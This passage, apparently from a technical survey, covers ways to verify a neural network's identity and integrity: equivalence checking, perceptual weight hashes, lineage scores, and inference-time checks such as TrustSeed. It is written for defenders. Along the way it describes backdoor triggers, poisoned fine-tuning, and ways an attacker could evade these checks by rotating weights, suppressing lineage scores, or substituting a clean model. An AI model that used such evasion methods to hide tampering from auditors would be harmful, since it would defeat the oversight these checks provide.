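For a network with one hidden layer, a complete canonical form exists in exact arithmetic. The example function f is flat on the far left, its slope rises by 6 at x = −1/3, and it falls by 1 at x = 2. Any one-hidden-layer ReLU network that computes f has these same bends, whatever its weights. A list of each bend's position and change in slope, together with the straight line on the far left, therefore identifies the function. This list also matches the pair above that scaling and sorting missed, since both networks compute a straight line without bends. With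 several inputs, the bends lie along planes (or their higher-dimensional equivalents), but the idea is the same.

This stops working with more layers, because the places where later layers bend the function depend on the earlier layers. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) reports that deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function takes polynomial time if they have one hidden layer, and is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers greater than one.

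A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, the proof is a list of the units that are active in a region of inputs where the two networks' outputs differ. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows an efficient method for any of them. To show that equivalence is coNP-complete, the paper turns a logical formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere exactly when the formula has no solution. Checking whether that network is equivalent to one that always outputs zero therefore determines whether the formula has a solution.

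If a canonical form C were exact for all networks with two hidden layers and ran in polynomial time, comparing C(N_1) with C(N_2) would decide equivalence in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. Most computer scientists think P does not equal NP. If they are right, a practical C must miss some equivalences or take very long on some networks.

Allowing small differences between outputs does not make the problem easier in general. Two networks are ε-equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs always differ by less than ε. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete too. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for top-1 equivalence, which only requires both networks to choose the same class. An appendix to its 2024 preprint also repairs a gap in the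 earlier ε-equivalence proof, which directly guessed an input that violates equivalence. The repaired proof guesses which units are active and finds the input by linear programming.

*Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network always outputs zero, even if it has only three hidden units. The proof uses inputs of 0 and 1 to encode the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. This is compatible with the result for one hidden layer because the network applies another ReLU and a sign function after the hidden layer. The hardness also depends on weights with many digits, since the splitting problem is easy for small numbers.

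These are worst-case results, and the problem may be easier for a trained network than for one built to encode a logical puzzle. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) considers this possibility for "generic" weights, which exclude special coincidences between the numbers. Its hardness proofs don't cover generic weights, but every network has a generic one arbitrarily close to it, and the paper takes this as strong evidence that the problem stays hard. This plausibility argument doesn't settle how hard the problem is for real models.

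A verifier can often avoid the general problem, because an honest provider that reorders or rotates a model knows what it did and can record the permutation or rotation in the load manifest. The verifier then applies the same change to the approved weights and compares digests. This check is exact for reordering and for scaling by powers of two. For rotations, both parties have to run the same arithmetic, as with any other deterministic load.

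### Programs that check equivalence

If nobody declares how one network was made from the other, a verifier can try to prove equivalence directly. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, translate both networks into one logical formula. A ReLU unit with input z and output h becomes the condition

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0).

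The formula also includes the condition that the two outputs differ. An SMT solver, a program that looks for solutions to logical and arithmetic conditions, then searches for an input that satisfies the whole formula. Any such input is a counterexample to equivalence, and if none exists, the networks are equivalent in real-number arithmetic. The proof does not cover hardware rounding errors.

In a test of the software on a laptop, the solver confirmed in about 24 minutes that two identical copies of a network with 5.6 million parameters were equivalent. Networks with different weights were far harder to check. Eleftheriadis and colleagues changed one parameter in a digit classifier with 7,960 parameters. The solver proved in 30 seconds that the two versions' outputs stayed within a generous tolerance of each other, but it could not prove within ten minutes that they always chose the same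 digit. When the researchers changed two parameters, every check timed out. Finding differences was much easier. For pairs of digit classifiers with up to about 200,000 parameters each, the solver took at most 45 seconds to find an input that gave different outputs.

VeryDiff, the tool from Teuber and colleagues, works faster by tracking the difference between the two networks from layer to layer. If x and y are the two networks' values before a layer with weights W_1 and W_2, then, leaving out the biases,

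W_1 x − W_2 y = (W_1 − W_2) y + W_1 (x − y).

Both terms on the right are small when the networks are similar. VeryDiff computes a range guaranteed to contain the difference, and splits the set of inputs into smaller pieces if the range is too wide to be conclusive. Reordering the units of one network would make W_1 − W_2 large and remove much of this advantage. Even an imperfect canonical form could therefore help by lining up the units first.

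Teuber and colleagues compared original networks with pruned copies, some of them trained further. For handwritten digits, the tool VeryDiff proved ε-equivalence in 352 cases, while the best competing tool did so in 175. For aircraft collision avoidance, the counts were 150 and 121. Li, Song and Li (2026) report in *SimCert* that the aircraft networks have only 300 neurons in six hidden layers. If the layers are equally wide, that is about 13,000 parameters, so Llama-3.1-8B is about 600,000 times as large. The proofs for digits also cover only small regions of inputs, such as slight changes to one image, whereas a semantic hash would have to account for every input.

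The SimCert tool gives a weaker guarantee but can cover larger regions. It certifies that the outputs differ by at most ε for at least a fraction γ of the inputs in a region. To compare a network with a pruned copy, it replaces the missing neurons with zeros. It then bounds the difference layer by layer and uses Bernstein's inequality to estimate how often the difference exceeds ε. Earlier methods use Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of possible values, while Bernstein's also uses their variance. For example, suppose a difference averages 0, always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and has a standard deviation of 0.05. The probability that it exceeds 0.4 is at most 73% by Hoeffding's inequality and at most 31% by Bernstein's.

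The largest networks Li and colleagues tested have five layers of 2,048 neurons, or roughly 20 million parameters, and classify small colour images. With 15% of the network pruned and ε at 0.12, SimCert certified 99.99% of the inputs when 30 randomly chosen pixels could each vary by up to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best worst-case method reached 0.37. An 8-billion-parameter model is about 400 times as large, and Li and colleagues leave transformers to future work. A guarantee for 99.99% of inputs also does little to protect against a backdoor, because whoever planted it can choose a trigger from the remaining 0.01%.

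Testing scales further than proof. In *Black Boxes, White Noise*, Farmahinifarahani and Lopes (2023) collected 56,355 classifiers from GitHub and compared networks by their outputs on random inputs. Their best measure distinguished similar from dissimilar networks with 94% accuracy. Their definition of equivalence also allows a fixed transformation of the inputs, so a network that expects pixels from 0 to 255 can match one that expects values from −1 to 1. A canonical form for the weights would miss this match unless it also covered the preprocessing. Random inputs are unlikely to include a rare trigger, so this method, like SimCert's percentages, would probably miss a difference that appears only when the trigger is present.

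### Tensor similarity

Equivalence is much easier to check in networks designed for it. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, study multilinear models, which multiply values together where an ordinary network would apply ReLU. Their basic layer computes

D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)),

where L, R and D are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The output is a polynomial in the inputs, and two polynomials are equal everywhere exactly when their coefficients are equal.

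The coefficients need a canonical form first. Suppose L picks out x_1 and R picks out x_2, so the layer computes x_1 x_2. Swapping L and R gives x_2 x_1, which is the same function, but the two tables of coefficients look different:

| | Coefficient of x_1 x_2 | Coefficient of x_2 x_1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 |
| L and R swapped | 0 | 1 |
| Either one after averaging | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Symmetrisation, which averages over the order of the inputs, removes the difference. Tensor similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two symmetrised arrays of coefficients. For a single layer, it equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other, so a network that computes f and one that computes 2f count as the same. Doubling a language model's final scores changes its next-word probabilities, just as halving the temperature would, so a verifier would also have to compare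 the overall scale.

In deep models the full array is too large to write down, because the number of coefficients grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomial. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues instead work through the layers in turn, symmetrising each one separately. A score of 1 still means that the functions are proportional, but equal functions can now get a lower score. For example, two networks can both compute x_1 x_2 x_3 x_4, one as (x_1 x_2)(x_3 x_4) and the other as (x_1 x_3)(x_2 x_4). Their first layers have no product in common, so the layer-by-layer method gives a similarity of 0.

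In one experiment relevant to tampering, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a classifier for photographed house numbers, then added a backdoor that made it read images with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on clean test images was 81%. To measure how clearly each method separated versions of the network saved before the attack from those saved after it, they subtracted the average similarity between the two groups from the average similarity within them. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a gap of 0.09, and comparing raw weights gave 0.15. Tensor similarity gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for the digit 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but that requires knowing the trigger.

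The largest model Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested is a two-layer language model with 2,885,632 parameters, about 1/2,800 the size of Llama-3.1-8B. Size may be the smaller obstacle, since the method relies on matrix products, which computers handle well. The bigger obstacle is that today's leading language models are not multilinear, and their softmax and other activation functions prevent the calculation. The researchers point to evidence that multilinear models can perform comparably to standard ones, but a verifier cannot choose the architecture of the model it has to check. The method also needs the complete weights of both models, so it cannot provide a short digest for an auditor to publish.

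## Weight hashes that tolerate fine-tuning and compression

Fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation change the function a model computes, so a canonical form can't match the altered model to the original. A perceptual model hash is meant to change very little under these operations, so that model owners can find stolen copies and websites can check uploads against thousands of registered models. The idea comes from image search, where a photograph's hash should stay nearly the same after someone resizes or recompresses it.

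A match between two such hashes could support the claim that the networks compute the same function, that they share ancestry, or that nobody has tampered with the copy. Only the second claim is true of a stolen model with an added backdoor. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 190 works and separates ownership checks from integrity checks. Proving ownership requires an identifier that survives modification, while integrity checks often use a fragile one that modification should break.

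### From weights to a short code

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual Hashing of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Model Copy Detection*, described what they believe is the first perceptual hash for neural networks. It works on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small grids of weights called kernels across an image. Later designs change the details but follow much the same outline:

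1. Select the weights that matter most, usually those with the largest absolute values.
2. Divide them into segments and calculate one or more features of each segment.
3. Turn the features into a code with a fixed number of bits.
4. Compare two codes by their Hamming distance, divided by the length of the code. Identical codes have a distance of 0, and two random codes have a distance of about 0.5.
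5. Report a match if the distance is below a threshold.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Hash*, use an especially simple rule for the third step. They take the largest value in each segment and write 1 if it exceeds the largest value in the next segment, and 0 otherwise. They do the same with the smallest values. Here is the rule for the largest values, with invented numbers:

| Model | Largest value in each of five segments | Code | Distance from the original |
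|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1, 3.2, 3.3, 5.0, 2.7 | 1001 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 4.0, 3.3, 3.2, 4.9, 2.8 | 1101 | 1/4 |
| Unrelated model | 4.6, 3.8, 3.1, 3.5, 4.0 | 1100 | 2/4 |

With a threshold of 0.32, the fine-tuned copy matches and the unrelated model doesn't. Fine-tuning changed all five values but flipped only one bit. That bit flipped because the second and third values were already nearly equal. Real codes have many more bits, so a few flips matter less.

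### Hashes for image classifiers

Chen and colleagues use features called normal-test statistics, which measure how far the weights in a segment depart from a normal distribution. They tested the hash on a library of 3,565 models and report that it was good at finding copies.

The method assumes that a CNN's weights are roughly bell-shaped. Yang and Chen (2025), in *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping*, point out that this happens only with certain starting values and a penalty on large weights, both of which are usual in CNN training. When they trained networks without either and then fine-tuned them, every distance between the original and fine-tuned hashes was above the threshold of 0.32, so the method missed all the copies. They chose these conditions to break the assumption, so the result is little evidence of how the method performs on networks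 trained in the usual way.

In 2022, Xiong and colleagues replaced the hand-picked statistics with a trained two-branch neural network. They also added a separate mechanism to locate tampered regions of the weights. But the piracy hash produced many false alarms and could match two models with entirely different structures.

Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Graph-Embedded Structure-Aware Perceptual Hashing for Neural Network Protection and Piracy Detection*, tried to fix this by hashing the architecture as well. They turn each model into a graph whose nodes stand for the inputs and outputs of its layers, with extra nodes in between. For example, a convolutional layer with two 2 × 2 kernels gets eight nodes in the middle. A second neural network turns this graph into a 128-bit structure code. They train it first on 188 small graphs of molecules, then on graphs of real image models, to give similar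 codes to graphs that differ by at most 5% of the nodes in a layer.

The weights go through a dual-branch network, one branch for convolutional layers and the other for fully connected ones, which produces a 50-bit code. A final layer merges the two codes into 100 bits. Liu and colleagues train it to minimise

D(pirated, original) − D(unrelated, original),

where D is the mean squared difference between two codes. For codes made of zeros and ones, this equals the normalised Hamming distance.

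Their data contains 2,569 models. These include ResNet, VGG, ShuffleNet and MobileNetV2 networks trained on small images, such as handwritten digits and photographs of animals and vehicles, and 325 models from TIMM, a public library of image models. The table shows how often each method reported a match, and its last row gives false alarms from 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of unrelated models.

| Pair | Graph hash, threshold 0.1 | Graph hash, threshold 0.5 | Xiong's hash, threshold 0.1 | Xiong's hash, threshold 0.5 |
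|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and fine-tuned copy | 100% | 100% | 96.88% | 100% |
| Original and copy without its smallest weights | 100% | 100% | 96.35% | 100% |
| Original and randomly pruned copy | 100% | 100% | 95.50% | 100% |
| Unrelated models | 2.69% | 10.45% | 9.50% | 17.46% |

The largest distance was 0.02 after fine-tuning and 0.0131 after pruning, even though pruning removed up to 90% of the weights. Among the 1,000 pairs of unrelated models, the smallest distance was 0.08. A threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 would have made no mistakes in these tests, although in a separate run of 200 pairs the closest two unrelated models were only 0.0181 apart.

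The hash tolerated random noise less well. When Liu and colleagues added strong noise to half of a model's weights, the hash matched only 60% of the altered copies at a threshold of 0.1. A threshold of 1.0 matched all of them, but also wrongly matched 19% of unrelated pairs in the smaller run.

The compared codes cannot have been binary, because the mean squared difference between two strings of zeros and ones is at most 1, and the reported distances go up to 374. The training formula rewards pushing unrelated models apart without limit. Rounding the codes to 100 actual bits could change the error rates, and a website would need real bits for the fast lookup that makes hashing attractive.

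The unrelated pairs are also easy for the structure code to tell apart, because two models drawn at random from TIMM usually have different architectures. If two companies independently train the same architecture, their models have identical structure codes and only the weights can distinguish them. Liu and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for such pairs.

None of the tests involved an attacker who knew the method. Liu and colleagues motivate their work with an adversary who adjusts a backdoored model until its hash matches that of a legitimate model, but they don't carry out this attack. They also train the hash on fine-tuned, pruned and noisy copies of models, then test it on the same kinds of copies.

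### Higher-order statistics

Yang and Chen return to hand-picked statistics, so their hash needs no trained network. Computing it took about one second per model on a six-core desktop processor.

They keep the largest sixteenth of the weights and divide them into equal segments. For the n weights x_1, …, x_n in a segment, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they compute the skewness S, which measures asymmetry, and the kurtosis K, which is large when a few values lie far from the rest:

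S = (1/n) Σ ((x_i − μ)/σ)³

K = (1/n) Σ ((x_i − μ)/σ)⁴

A segment with the weights −2, −1, 1 and 4 has S ≈ 0.50 and K ≈ 1.76. If fine-tuning changes the weights to −2.1, −1, 1.1 and 3.9, S falls to about 0.42 and K to about 1.70.

A list of 21 numbers describes the architecture. The first is the number of convolutional layers divided by 20, capped at 1, and the others give each layer's share of the convolutional weights for up to 20 layers. A network with two convolutional layers of 150 and 2,400 weights gets 0.1, 0.06 and 0.94, followed by 18 zeros.

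The program compresses the features with a logarithm, scales them to between 0 and 1, rounds each to one of a fixed number of levels, and writes the level in binary. The whole code has 484 bits, which fits 50 segments with four bits per feature, since 4 × (50 + 50 + 21) = 484. Plain binary is slightly awkward here because moving from level 7 (0111) to level 8 (1000) flips all four bits, even if the feature barely changed.

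The final distance gives most weight to the statistics:

D = 0.8 × D_statistics + 0.2 × D_structure.

Yang and Chen tested eight CNNs, six trained on small colour photographs and two on handwritten digits. They trained the networks from uniformly distributed starting weights and did not penalise large weights, because the normal-test hash fails under these conditions. The 28 distances between different networks ranged from 0.3485 to 0.5085, so none fell below the threshold of 0.32. Even if these pairs were independent, 28 correct results would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%.

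For modified copies, Yang and Chen plot the distances and report how they compare with the threshold:

| Modification | Result |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the six photograph classifiers on house numbers | All below 0.32 |
| Pruning, then ten rounds of further training | All below 0.32 if pruning removed less than 70% |
| Distilling into a student with the same architecture | All below 0.32 |

The distillation result makes it harder to treat a match as proof of copied weights. Yang and Chen don't say how they initialised their students. If the students started from random weights, they inherited none of their teachers' weights, and the match must come from something else the two networks share, such as their architecture or training method.

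Comparing independently trained networks of the same architecture would help to settle this, but all eight originals have different architectures. When two networks share an architecture, D_structure is zero, so their statistics codes must differ in at least 40% of their bits to reach the threshold (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32). It is unclear whether codes from two ordinary training runs differ that much.

Yang and Chen encrypt the code by combining it with secret random bits (an XOR operation), so that a thief cannot estimate it and adjust the model to escape detection. But if both codes use the same key, the key cancels in the comparison:

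(code 1 ⊕ key) ⊕ (code 2 ⊕ key) = code 1 ⊕ code 2.

A thief who knows the formulas can compute both unencrypted codes and measure the same distance without the key. Yang and Chen did not test this attack.

### A separate hash for tampering

The second hash from Yang and Chen is meant to change after any tampering and show where it happened. It divides the flattened, normalised weights of a larger model into 450 blocks and takes the mean of each. A chaotic map, a formula whose repeated use turns tiny differences into large ones, then amplifies any change in the mean. Starting from x_0 = the block's mean and q_0 = x_0/2, the program repeats these two steps 100 times:

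x_{n+1} = 0.2 x_n (1 − x_n) + 2 x_n cos(q_n)

q_{n+1} = q_n + x_n

The hash stores the sign and first four digits of the result. When Yang and Chen added random noise at tampering rates of 10% to 50%, the hash flagged at least 99.6% of the affected blocks. Without the chaotic map, it flagged between 31% and 95%.

This score counts only the altered blocks that the hash flagged, so a method that flagged every block would get 100%. Yang and Chen don't say whether the hash also flagged untouched blocks. If the normalisation uses statistics of the whole model, changing one block would also shift the values in all the others, and the chaotic map would amplify those shifts.

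Hashing block means can also miss a swap of two weights within a block, which can change what the network computes but leaves the mean unchanged, apart from rounding. An ordinary SHA-256 digest of each block would detect the swap and locate changes as precisely as the block means do. It would also avoid the rounding differences between machines, which 100 rounds of a chaotic map could amplify into different hashes for identical weights.

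### An outside test on image adapters

He and colleagues compared their own hash with several others, including the normal-test, higher-order and graph-embedded hashes described above. They used LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. They took 500 adapters from the sharing site Civitai and made 11 altered versions of each by adding noise, removing weights, simplifying the matrices or rewriting the adapter in a mathematically equivalent form.

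They set each method's threshold so that the method flagged a fixed share of unrelated adapters, then measured how many altered copies it caught.

| Hash | Copies caught at 1% false alarms | Copies caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-test statistics | 89.77% | 87.50% |
| Higher-order statistics | 35.23% | 23.30% |
| Graph-embedded | 70.45% | 70.45% |
| LoRA-Hash | 100% | 99.43% |

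The oldest of the three earlier designs did best, and the higher-order hash missed every copy altered by noise or matrix simplification. He and colleagues stand to benefit when competing hashes fail, and they tested hashes designed for CNNs on adapters, well outside their intended use. Most values in an adapter are close to zero and a few are very large, so statistics of whole segments carry less information. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a published error rate holds for another kind of model.

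LoRA-Hash did much worse in a stress test with models that were harder to tell apart. It caught 51% of copies at a 1% false-alarm rate, almost the same share as the normal-test hash. The main tests used alterations that were fixed in advance and did not target a particular hash. In an appendix, He and colleagues consider attackers who adapt to the method.

They also derive a theoretical false-alarm rate by treating each bit as a coin flip. For a code of L bits and a threshold τ, the rate is about

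Φ((τ − 0.5) × 2√L),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They warn that real rates are higher, because adapters for the same base model share patterns. The eight CNNs from Yang and Chen show a similar effect. Random codes of 484 bits would almost always be between 0.43 and 0.57 apart, but 18 of the 28 pairs were closer than 0.43.

### Signatures of ancestry in language models

Fine-tuning shifts a language model's weights so little that one can look for shared ancestry between models by comparing their weights directly. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes HuRef, a fingerprint that Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, as relying on the way a language model's parameters settle by the end of pretraining. But a direct comparison fails if a thief reorders or rescales the hidden units.

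Thakur and Khoury avoid this by multiplying matrices before comparing them. In each layer of a transformer, a matrix W_in reads from the residual stream and a matrix W_out writes back to it. Their product,

M = W_out W_in,

takes the stream's d coordinates to the same d coordinates. Reordering the hidden units, or rescaling them in a way that preserves the function, changes both matrices but leaves M the same.

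Training gives these products a common pattern. Much more of M than one would expect by chance is a multiple of the identity matrix I, the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Thakur and Khoury suggest that this happens because each layer only learns a correction to a stream that already carries the information, though they call the explanation plausible rather than proven. Independently trained models share the pattern, so it is no evidence of ancestry. They therefore split M into two parts,

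M = (tr(M)/d) I + E,

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, and keep only the remainder E.

An example with invented 2 × 2 matrices shows the effect. Semicolons separate rows, and the cosine measures how closely two matrices point in the same direction.

| Model | M | Cosine with A's M | E | Cosine with A's E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−3, 1; 0, −3) | 1 | (0, 1; 0, 0) | 1 |
| Fine-tuned copy of A | (−3.1, 1.1; 0.1, −2.9) | 1.00 | (−0.1, 1.1; 0.1, 0.1) | 0.99 |
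| Unrelated model | (−3, 0; 1, −3) | 0.95 | (0, 0; 1, 0) | 0 |

In real models the common part matters much less. The average cosine between small GPT-2-style models with no shared ancestry was 0.027 before removing the common part and 0.0015 afterwards. The cosine separated related from unrelated models perfectly with or without the subtraction, which only widened the margin.

To compare two models, Thakur and Khoury calculate the cosine between the remainders of every pair of layers, one from each model. They then find the best one-to-one pairing of the layers and average the cosines over those pairs to get the lineage score. They call two models related if their score exceeds the highest score between the reference model and any independently trained one.

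### How well the lineage score works

The main language-model test used eight models with about 30 million parameters each, trained separately on short stories, three of which served as test models. Descendants scored as follows:

| Relation to the test model | Number of pairs | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 |
| Merged with a LoRA adapter | 3 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 0.980 |
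| Pruned by 30% to 70% | 9 | 0.855 |

The highest score among 21 independent pairs and three distilled students was 0.004. This gives an AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one) of 1.0. The gap was narrower for small non-language networks, where one descendant that had lost 85% of its weights scored 0.58 and the highest unrelated score was 0.20.

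Thakur and Khoury also compared ten public models with Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.995 and Vicuna-7B 0.996. CodeLlama-7B, which had extensive further training on code, scored only 0.336. They write that all seven unrelated models scored below 0.00005 in absolute value, but their table gives 0.0004 for OpenLLaMA-7B, which is still about 800 times smaller than CodeLlama's score.

These tests produced no errors, but they are too small to establish a low error rate. With n independent models for comparison, the smallest p-value the ranking can give is 1/(n + 1). For seven models, that is 1/8, or 12.5%. Adding copies of the same models doesn't lower this minimum, because copies aren't independent.

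The paper's claim to cover six language-model families (GPT-2, BERT, Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1) refers to the shared identity pattern. Thakur and Khoury used this pattern to match each layer's input matrix with its output matrix, and succeeded every time on the main path. This confirms that the pattern exists in all six families, but doesn't establish that the score can detect ancestry in each of them. Llama 2 is the only public family for which they report scores against a set of unrelated models.

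The tests covered disguised copies of models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. Shuffling the hidden units changed the lineage score by less than one ten-millionth, while a direct comparison of the weights lost more than 93% of its signal. A method that lines up the hidden units first was as accurate as the lineage score in the controlled tests, but took 388 milliseconds per pair of small language models instead of 5.

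Rotating the residual stream is a more serious threat. Thakur and Khoury accept that a rotation would destroy the score, but argue that the learned gains in the normalisation steps rule it out for GPT-2, Llama and Mistral. However, QuaRot and SpinQuant merge those gains into the next matrix before rotating. The product then becomes QMQᵀ, and its remainder will generally bear little resemblance to the old one. A rotated copy of a Llama model could therefore score close to zero even though it computes the same function. Someone who quantises a model with one of these methods might hide its ancestry by accident. A verifier could probably undo the rotation by aligning the two models' vocabulary matrices, but Thakur and Khoury don't test this.

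They did test an attacker who knows the scoring method and uses training to lower the score while trying to preserve the outputs. On a small 24-layer network, an unrelated model scored 0.084. The attacker lowered a copy's score to 0.083, just under that level, which raised the network's error measure by 1.5%. Lowering the score to 0.054 raised the error measure by 12%. The increase in error is small enough to worry a verifier, although the attack may be harder or easier on a large language model.

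Computing the lineage score also requires the weights of both models, which must have the same number of layers and the same width. The score does not show which model was derived from the other.

It is also long for a hash. For Llama-2-7B, the remainders contain 32 × 4,096², or about 537 million, numbers. SimHash, an older technique included in He and colleagues' comparison, could in principle shorten them. It picks random directions and stores one bit for each, showing whether the list of numbers points towards or away from that direction. On average, two codes differ in a fraction θ/180° of their bits, where θ is the angle between the lists. If the layers are in the same order, a score of 0.995 gives about 3%, CodeLlama's 0.336 gives 39%, and an unrelated model gives 50%. With 1,024 bits, the standard deviation of these figures is only about 1.6 percentage points, so CodeLlama could still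 be distinguished from an unrelated model. Thakur and Khoury report no test of such a code.

### Which claim a match supports

None of these hashes shows that two models compute the same function. He et al. come closest, because they label an altered adapter as a copy in their tests only if its images still look like the original's, but their hash depends only on the weights. Most of these methods are also designed to match a fine-tuned model to its original, although the two compute different functions.

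Similar behaviour doesn't produce a high lineage score either. The distilled students from Thakur and Khoury chose the same next word as their teachers 79% of the time but scored about 0.002. Independently trained models agreed almost as often, so the students were only slightly better imitators. Even so, a low score is expected for any student that starts with fresh random weights.

A match is also poor evidence that nobody has tampered with a model. Liu and colleagues explicitly want tampered copies to match, because a thief may have altered the stolen model. Only the tamper-location hash is designed to check integrity, and it was tested against random noise, not a careful attacker.

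| Method | Same function | Same ancestry | Untampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-test hash | No | Some evidence, mainly for CNNs trained in the usual way | No |
| Graph-embedded hash | No | Some evidence, mostly against unrelated models with other architectures | No, tampered copies should match |
| Higher-order piracy hash | No | Weak, since distilled students match too | No |
| Tamper-location hash | No | No | Against random noise only |
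| LoRA-Hash | No | Good for lightly altered adapters, weaker in the stress test | No |
| Lineage score | No | Good for compatible models, if nobody has rotated the stream or suppressed the score | No |

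## Identifying a model by what it computes

The perceptual hashes and the lineage score are all computed from the weights, which a company running a closed model is unlikely to hand over. A verifier can instead send the server an input and check a digest of the resulting activations or outputs. In most of these schemes, the verifier still needs a reference copy of the model to compute the expected result.

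*CheckNet* (Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung, 2019), an early method, avoids the reference run by training a small network to predict a 64-bit code of an image classifier's output from the input alone. The client compares this prediction with the code of the output it receives, and a second check is meant to detect manipulated outputs. On the MobileNet classifier, the AUROC was 0.98 for random outputs and 0.88 for old results passed off as new ones. The method can catch a device that skips the computation, but it probably can't distinguish between closely related models, because small changes to the output often leave the code unchanged.

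### One inference as an integrity check

Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *TrustSeed*, check language models on devices such as shop chatbots. The verifier owns the model and keeps a reference copy. The attacker can alter the weights on the device but cannot get into its TEE. A check works as follows:

1. The verifier sends the TEE a random token and a secret random seed.
2. The TEE uses the seed to choose several hundred weights and changes each one relative to its current value. The verifier makes the same changes to its reference copy.
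3. The device and the verifier each run the altered model once on the token.
4. The TEE hashes the activations of the last hidden layer together with the output probabilities, signs the digest and sends it to the verifier.
5. The verifier compares this digest with its own, and the TEE uses the seed to undo the changes.

Without the temporary weight changes, an attacker could prepare the answers in advance, because GPT-2 has only 50,257 tokens and a table with the right digest for each would be small. Each change is relative to the weight's current value, because overwriting the weight with a fixed value could undo an attacker's alteration. Alsharkawy and colleagues found that changing 700 weights flipped about 30% of the output bits, compared with 50% for unrelated outputs, and that changing more weights made little further difference.

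They describe the method as reliable even for single-bit changes, but in their own test it caught one random flip only about 70% of the time. They flipped the most significant bit of randomly chosen weights in RoBERTa and GPT-2 Medium, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. Detection reached 100% at seven flips, which is about what one would expect if each flip had an independent 70% chance of detection (1 − 0.3⁷ = 99.98%).

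One likely reason for the misses is that running the model on a single token doesn't use every weight. The model reads only that token's embedding, which is its row in the vocabulary matrix. Changing any other row doesn't affect the digest unless the model has tied weights, meaning it uses the same matrix again for its output.

The deliberate attacks were easier to catch, and TrustSeed detected all of them:

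| Attack | Model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping three important bits | RoBERTa | Accuracy fell from 94% to 50% |
| Flipping one important bit | GPT-2 Medium | Perplexity, an error measure, rose from 37.7 to 7 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned | RoBERTa and GPT-2 Medium | The trigger always worked, and normal accuracy barely changed |
| Editing 2% of the weights | GPT-2 XL | The trigger always worked, and normal accuracy did not change |

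The check was between 7 and 127 times as fast as hashing the whole model. The largest figure comes from GPT-2 XL on a desktop with an RTX 3090. Alsharkawy and colleagues attribute it to the GPU, which speeds up inference more than their hashing baseline. A hash designed for GPUs, such as Sentry's, would probably narrow the gap. One pass through an ordinary model also has to read nearly every weight, so in principle the two checks should take about the same time.

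TrustSeed is less suited to detecting a dishonest cloud provider. Inference runs outside the TEE, so an attacker could look for the altered weights, copy the changes to a clean model and return that model's answer. Alsharkawy and colleagues argue that this would take too long and cause a timeout, but they don't report testing this. The attacker would mainly have to compare two copies of the weights, which takes a GPU only a few times as long as the inference.

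### Why honest machines disagree

TrustSeed uses an ordinary cryptographic hash, so the device and the verifier must compute exactly the same bits. Alsharkawy and colleagues treat this as given, because the same weights and input always lead to the same activations in exact arithmetic. Real processors round after each addition, and the result depends on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic,

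(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0,

because representable numbers of that size are 8 apart and rounding removes the 1. However,

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

Each activation in a language model is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products, which a GPU divides among parallel units. The chip fixes part of the order of addition. For example, the matrix units of an A100 add eight products at a time to a running total. Software divides longer sums based on the shapes of the matrices, which depend on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. The last digits of the values computed for one user can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

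These differences can grow large enough to change the answer. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the scores that one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, assigned to "yes" and "no" when asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup:

| Serving engine | Attention software | GPU | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | FlashAttention | A100 | 0.378 | 0.622 |
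| SGLang | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| TensorRT-LLM | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.562 | 0.438 |

A verifier has no simple correction to apply. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Using four L40S GPUs instead of two seemed to increase the variation in the model's probabilities, but on A100s, two GPUs often gave slightly more variation than four.

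### TOPLOC, a hash that tolerates rounding

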